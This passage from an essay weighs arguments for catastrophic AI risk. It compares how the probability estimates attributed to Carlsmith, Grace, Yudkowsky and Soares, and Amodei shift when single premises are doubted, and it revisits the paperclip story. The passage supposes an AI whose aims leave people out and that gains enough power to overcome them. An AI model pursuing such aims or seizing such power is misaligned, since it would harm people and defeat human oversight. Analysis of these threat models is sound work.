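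These objections affect the three versions very differently. To be 95% certain of disaster, someone with a chain of five premises has to be about 99% sure of each. If one of Grace's doubts lowers a single premise to 70%, the total falls to about 67%. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who assume that somebody builds a superintelligence, need near-certainty about its motives and its victory. Halving one of Carlsmith's premises, from 40% to 20%, cuts his 5% to about 2.6%, which is still a serious danger. Grace likewise considers the risk "a reasonable concern" but doesn't see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

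The paperclip story was right that an AI can be dangerous without hating people, if its aims leave people out and it has enough power to pursue them. But the story omitted the condition that somebody has to build such a machine first, and it didn't explain why training would produce those aims or why the machine would win.

Whether Amodei's version is an iron man depends on whose view it is meant to represent. It is his own view, and Hinton or Hubinger, who put the risk at 10% or somewhat more, could probably accept it with little change. But Yudkowsky and Soares think that building a superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone, so a sceptic who attributed Amodei's version to them would replace their claim with one that is much easier to defend. Grace's objections are aimed at confidence like theirs.
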